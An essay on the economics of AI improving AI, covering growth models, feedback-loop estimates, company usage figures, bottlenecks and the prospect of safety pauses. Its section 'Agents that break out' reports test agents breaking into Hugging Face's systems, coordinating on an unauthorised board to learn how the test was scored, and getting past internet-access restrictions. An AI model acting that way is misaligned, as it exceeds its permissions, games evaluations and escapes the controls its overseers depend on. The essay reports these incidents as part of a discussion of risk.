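Steam engines and computers also helped to improve themselves. Newcomen's engines pumped water out of the coal mines that supplied their fuel. Engineers laid out the first microprocessors largely by hand, but nobody could do that for billions of transistors, so chip designers now depend on computers. Some experts think AI's role in research is just as ordinary, a "mundane extension of existing software tools", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on a workshop it hosted in July 2025.

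Steam engines helped indirectly with the design of better engines. They made coal cheaper by draining mines, but cheap coal gave mine owners little reason to want a more efficient engine. Computers helped more directly, by taking over part of the work of designing new computers. AI systems can do more of the design work because they can suggest an experiment, write the code, run it and analyse the results.

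Economists have a simple model of when such feedback makes progress accelerate. Charles Jones, who later co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published it in 1995:

growth rate = *k* × effort^*λ* ÷ level^*β*.

The level is how advanced the technology is, the growth rate is its percentage improvement each year, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra research effort helps. It equals 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and is lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances.

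Suppose research effort grows in proportion to the level, as it might if AI did all the research and a system twice as good did twice as much. Then

growth rate ∝ level^*λ* ÷ level^*β* = level^(*λ* − *β*).

If *λ* is larger than *β*, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If *λ* is smaller, every improvement lowers the growth rate, and progress fades unless somebody adds effort from outside.

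The ratio of *λ* to *β* can be estimated from any long period of steady growth, when the additional effort must have just offset the additional difficulty. The density of chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Therefore

*λ* ÷ *β* ≈ 21 ÷ 4.2 = 5.

By this test chips should have improved explosively, but they did not, because research effort grew by only a fifth of a doubling for each doubling of density. Nearly all of that growth came from chip firms paying for more people and equipment, and little came from the denser chips themselves. New factories also took years to build, and no research budget could stop transistors from leaking current at low voltages.

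A better AI model might. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether it produces enough. "Recursive self-improvement" is the usual name for AI improving AI, but people use it for anything from slight assistance to full automation. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute. That depends on the product of three effects:

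strength of the loop = return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI's capability.

Above one, progress accelerates. Below one, it slows down unless outside inputs keep growing.

The return to research is the same ratio that came to 5 for chips. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1 for AI, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last effect they use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which tripling efficiency adds about seven points. This corresponds to a value of 6.5 in their formula. The loop therefore reaches a strength of one if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by

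1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 15%.

The reported productivity gain so far is well short of 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

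The result is sensitive to its inputs. The tripling of efficiency comes from a study of pretraining, while Anson Ho's best guess for all stages of training is tenfold a year. Using Ho's figure alone would push the loop past one. But research needs more than staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, so a fourfold gain for the staff raises total research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6-fold. The table applies both changes to their formula.

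| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Rise in research effort over the 16 points | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4-fold | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 4-fold | 1.18 |
| 3-fold | 1.6-fold | 0.19 |
| 10-fold | 1.6-fold | 0.39 |

Three of the four combinations fall short, but all four average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each further point to keep growing. Two of the group, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

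### Evidence from the AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The scale runs from 0, for work without AI, to 5, for work in which no human takes part. At level 4, the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude was at level 4 for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from its own records, including Slack messages. The index does not measure how much faster the models improve as a result of Claude's work.

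In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai reports figures from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Over the previous three months, the average engineer had contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Since April, the company's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has been worth more than its payroll, excluding shares given to staff.

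The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, though. By METR's estimate, Anthropic was improving its models only about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. The periods don't match exactly, but that can't explain the gap between 45 and two. Some of the extra code may be worth little, and some of it has to wait for slower parts of the process.

One of those slower parts is checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. The company recognised this as an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that also limits processors with many cores. If a share *s* of the work goes *m* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

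1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *m*).

Imagine a research project that spends half its time on coding. If AI makes the coding 45 times faster, the whole project goes

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 45) ≈ 1.96

times as fast. Making the coding infinitely fast would raise this only to 2.

Running experiments is another constraint, since AI can write them faster than a company can find chips to run them on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models.

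AI models are getting better at judgement, which people often name as the part of research that will be hardest for AI. When Anthropic compared choices in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat the company's human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. Models have also become good at reproducing other people's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. The best success rate was about 20% in 2024, and fifteen months later models had almost mastered the test.

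OpenAI announced in September that it had achieved its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. The company had already reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. It did not publish the starting share, which may have been tiny, but few companies would use scarce chips on a tool that didn't help.

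Most of this evidence comes from companies with an interest in how people interpret it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of the company's staff. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing its small sample and the wording of its questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research.

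An acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that a computer can easily check, such as making a program use its chips more efficiently. If the program already gets half the possible performance from its chips, automated research can at most double that performance. Progress would speed up, then stop once a company had used up the easy gains.

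Even a strong loop needs time for each round. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capability cannot shoot up towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time for one round rapidly falls to zero. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of rounds fits into

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 years.

But if no round can take less than three months, there can be at most four a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential, because each round might bring a larger gain than the last. Training a large model currently takes weeks or months, and designing and making a new chip takes longer.

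Anthropic describes a future in which progress stalls, either because exponential curves turn out to be S-curves or because chips and energy run short. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers this unlikely because no flattening is visible so far. That is weak evidence, since an S-curve at a tenth of its ceiling looks almost exactly like an exponential.

### Replacing workers across tasks

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and the workers they displaced moved to others. A power loom, for example, could not keep accounts. AI might learn to do both the accounts and the jobs accountants would move to, so displaced workers would have fewer places to go. *Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) argues that AI has more in common with writing than with the steam engine, because it extends people's ability to think and can be useful in any job that involves information.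 The paper cites a test in which an AI system looked for risks in confidentiality agreements. The system was 94% accurate and took 26 seconds, while twenty lawyers averaged 85% and 92 minutes.

As a theory of growth, their argument is thin. Their equations define a productivity revolution as a rise in productivity above an unspecified threshold, so they can't show whether AI is causing one. The legal example also illustrates how little one fast task may change. The AI system was about 212 times as fast as the lawyers, but if a lawyer spends a tenth of the week reviewing contracts, Amdahl's law gives

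1 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 ÷ 212) ≈ 1.11,

or an 11% increase in the lawyer's total output. The client meetings and negotiations take as long as before.

The same happens in a whole economy when people need many things. Light became hundreds of times cheaper, but people did not become hundreds of times richer, because they also needed food, housing and transport. As a good gets cheaper, people usually spend a smaller share of their income on it, and further improvements matter less. Growth then depends on the tasks that have not improved, which economists call bottlenecks.

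Bottlenecks still leave room for enormous gains. If AI did 90% of all tasks at almost no cost, and people moved all their working time to the other 10%, output could rise tenfold. Over thirty years, that would be growth of 8% a year, far more than steam or electricity ever produced. Growth would then slow again, unless AI learned to do the remaining tasks too.

Economists who expect explosive growth think it would, and this is their main disagreement with those who expect AI to resemble earlier technologies. Even then, production would need materials, energy and machines, and crops would take a season to grow. Customers or the law might also require a person for some work, such as judging a criminal case.

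Physical work will probably take longer to automate than office work, but robots are improving. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. At that rate, someone has to deal with 40 failures for every thousand parts, so the robot changes the worker's job more than it removes it.

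Managers do not yet report that AI is replacing many workers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. A firm that produces 0.8% more with workers who are each 1.4% more productive needs about 0.6% fewer workers, a decline that ordinary turnover could absorb.

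AI research may be automated well before most other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" abilities that help to improve algorithms from the "broad" abilities that most of the economy needs, and point out that the feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. AI progress could therefore accelerate in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, while hospitals and building sites hardly changed. The economic effects of AI would then lag even further behind the technology than those of electricity did.

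### Software that needs power stations

AI reaches users through devices they already own, and Fang and colleagues note that ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months of its launch. But AI is more expensive to run than most software. A spreadsheet runs on the customer's own computer and costs its maker almost nothing each time someone opens it, whereas a large model usually runs in a data centre, and an agent that works on a problem for hours occupies expensive chips the whole time.

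The supply of those chips is growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity rises about 3.3-fold a year. Demand could still grow faster. If the number of users doubled and each used ten times as much computing, the world would need 20 times the capacity, which would take two and a half years to build at that pace. More efficient models would shorten the wait. Local opposition to data centres could slow construction, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

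AI may also help firms adopt it, which steam engines could not do. When Detroit Edison wanted factories to use electric motors, it had to send engineers to each one. An AI company can give every customer an agent that connects old programs, cleans up data and trains the staff. If these agents keep getting better and cheaper, adopting AI could require less of the complementary investment that delayed the payoff from electricity and computers.

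Anthropic's own growth looks like an example. According to Rai, its headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while its quarterly revenue rose 86-fold, and the company partly credits Claude. But revenue also rises when customers want more of a product, however its maker organises the work. Anthropic is also a young company that has few old systems to replace and knows Claude better than its customers do, so an established insurer would be a harder test.

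Technical help doesn't remove every obstacle. An agent can draft a plan to abolish a department, but the managers still have to agree to it, and somebody has to accept the blame if the new system fails. The shortage of reviewers at Anthropic suggests that AI can also create organisational obstacles, by producing work faster than an organisation can decide what to do with it.

### Progress without a unit

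Engineers can count the transistors on a chip, but AI's capability has no comparable unit, so researchers have to rely on tests that soon become too easy. Sarma and colleagues found that models often master leading benchmarks within two years. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that some tests meant to stay difficult for years now do so for only months.

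One way round this is to compare models with each other. On the Arena leaderboard, people see two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer, and each model gets a rating like a chess player's. In March 2026 the top four companies were within 25 points of each other. Under the usual chess formula, a 25-point lead means that people choose the better model in

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−25/400)) ≈ 54%

of comparisons. A rating of this kind shows which model people prefer but not how much useful work either can do, and a model's rating can fall because its rivals have improved.

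Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. The best reasoning models gain about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which makes a straight line. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as *e* raised to the power of the score, because their model deals in percentage changes. On that scale, the same models become about 1.2 million times as capable every year. Neither scale is wrong, so "AI doubled in capability" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the scale, whereas doubling the number of transistors always means the same thing.

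Older technologies had measurement problems too. Transistor counts kept rising after 2005 while processor speeds stalled, so the count stopped being a good guide to what buyers got. Duty was a better measure for the Cornish engines because it measured what mine owners cared about. AI's nearest equivalent is probably the cost of completing a particular real task to an acceptable standard. That cost can be measured for individual tasks but not combined into a single figure for AI as a whole.

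AI's scaling laws also have a weaker basis than some of the rules behind the chip. Researchers found them by fitting curves to the results of training runs, and a fitted curve does not show what would make it fail. Dennard derived his scaling rule from physics, so engineers could see that it would fail when the voltage stopped falling. AI is not exceptional in this respect, since Moore also fitted his line to past data, and it held for decades.

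### Agents that break out

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack and coordinated it on an unauthorised message board. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

Steam boilers also did terrible unintended damage, which engineers reduced with safety valves, better metal and regular inspection. But an exploding boiler damages only what is near it, and the same weakness tends to cause the next explosion. An AI agent can look for a way around a barrier and try another if that fails, so its makers have to anticipate actions as well as faults. They also have to monitor many agents at once. Mint reports that about 30,000 were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in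 August. An automatic monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI responded to the attack by pausing some of its training. The pause lasted two weeks. In September, the company paused the training of its most capable models again after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access.

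Nuclear power suggests how safety concerns can slow a technology for much longer. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American regulator stopped licensing new reactors for about a year. The rules that followed also applied to plants already under construction, whose owners were paying interest on their loans. The accident was only one of nuclear power's problems, but the added requirements made recovery harder.

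A pause costs an AI company less than it costs the owner of a half-built reactor. The company can use its chips for other work, and when it finds a fix, it can apply it to every copy of a model at once. So far, AI companies have also paused by choice, whereas a reactor's owner needed the regulator's consent to restart work. The leading companies kept releasing models through the autumn, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, although OpenAI let only approved customers use a model that finds security flaws.

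Competition makes a longer voluntary pause difficult. In a statement published by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the signatories warn that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress everywhere at once. Anthropic has called for a way to pause that rivals could verify, since one company stopping alone would mostly change who was in the lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for government regulation in September, but President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. A serious accident could quickly change the political response. If a government then required approval for each large training run, every round of the feedback loop would take longer, however good AI had become at research.
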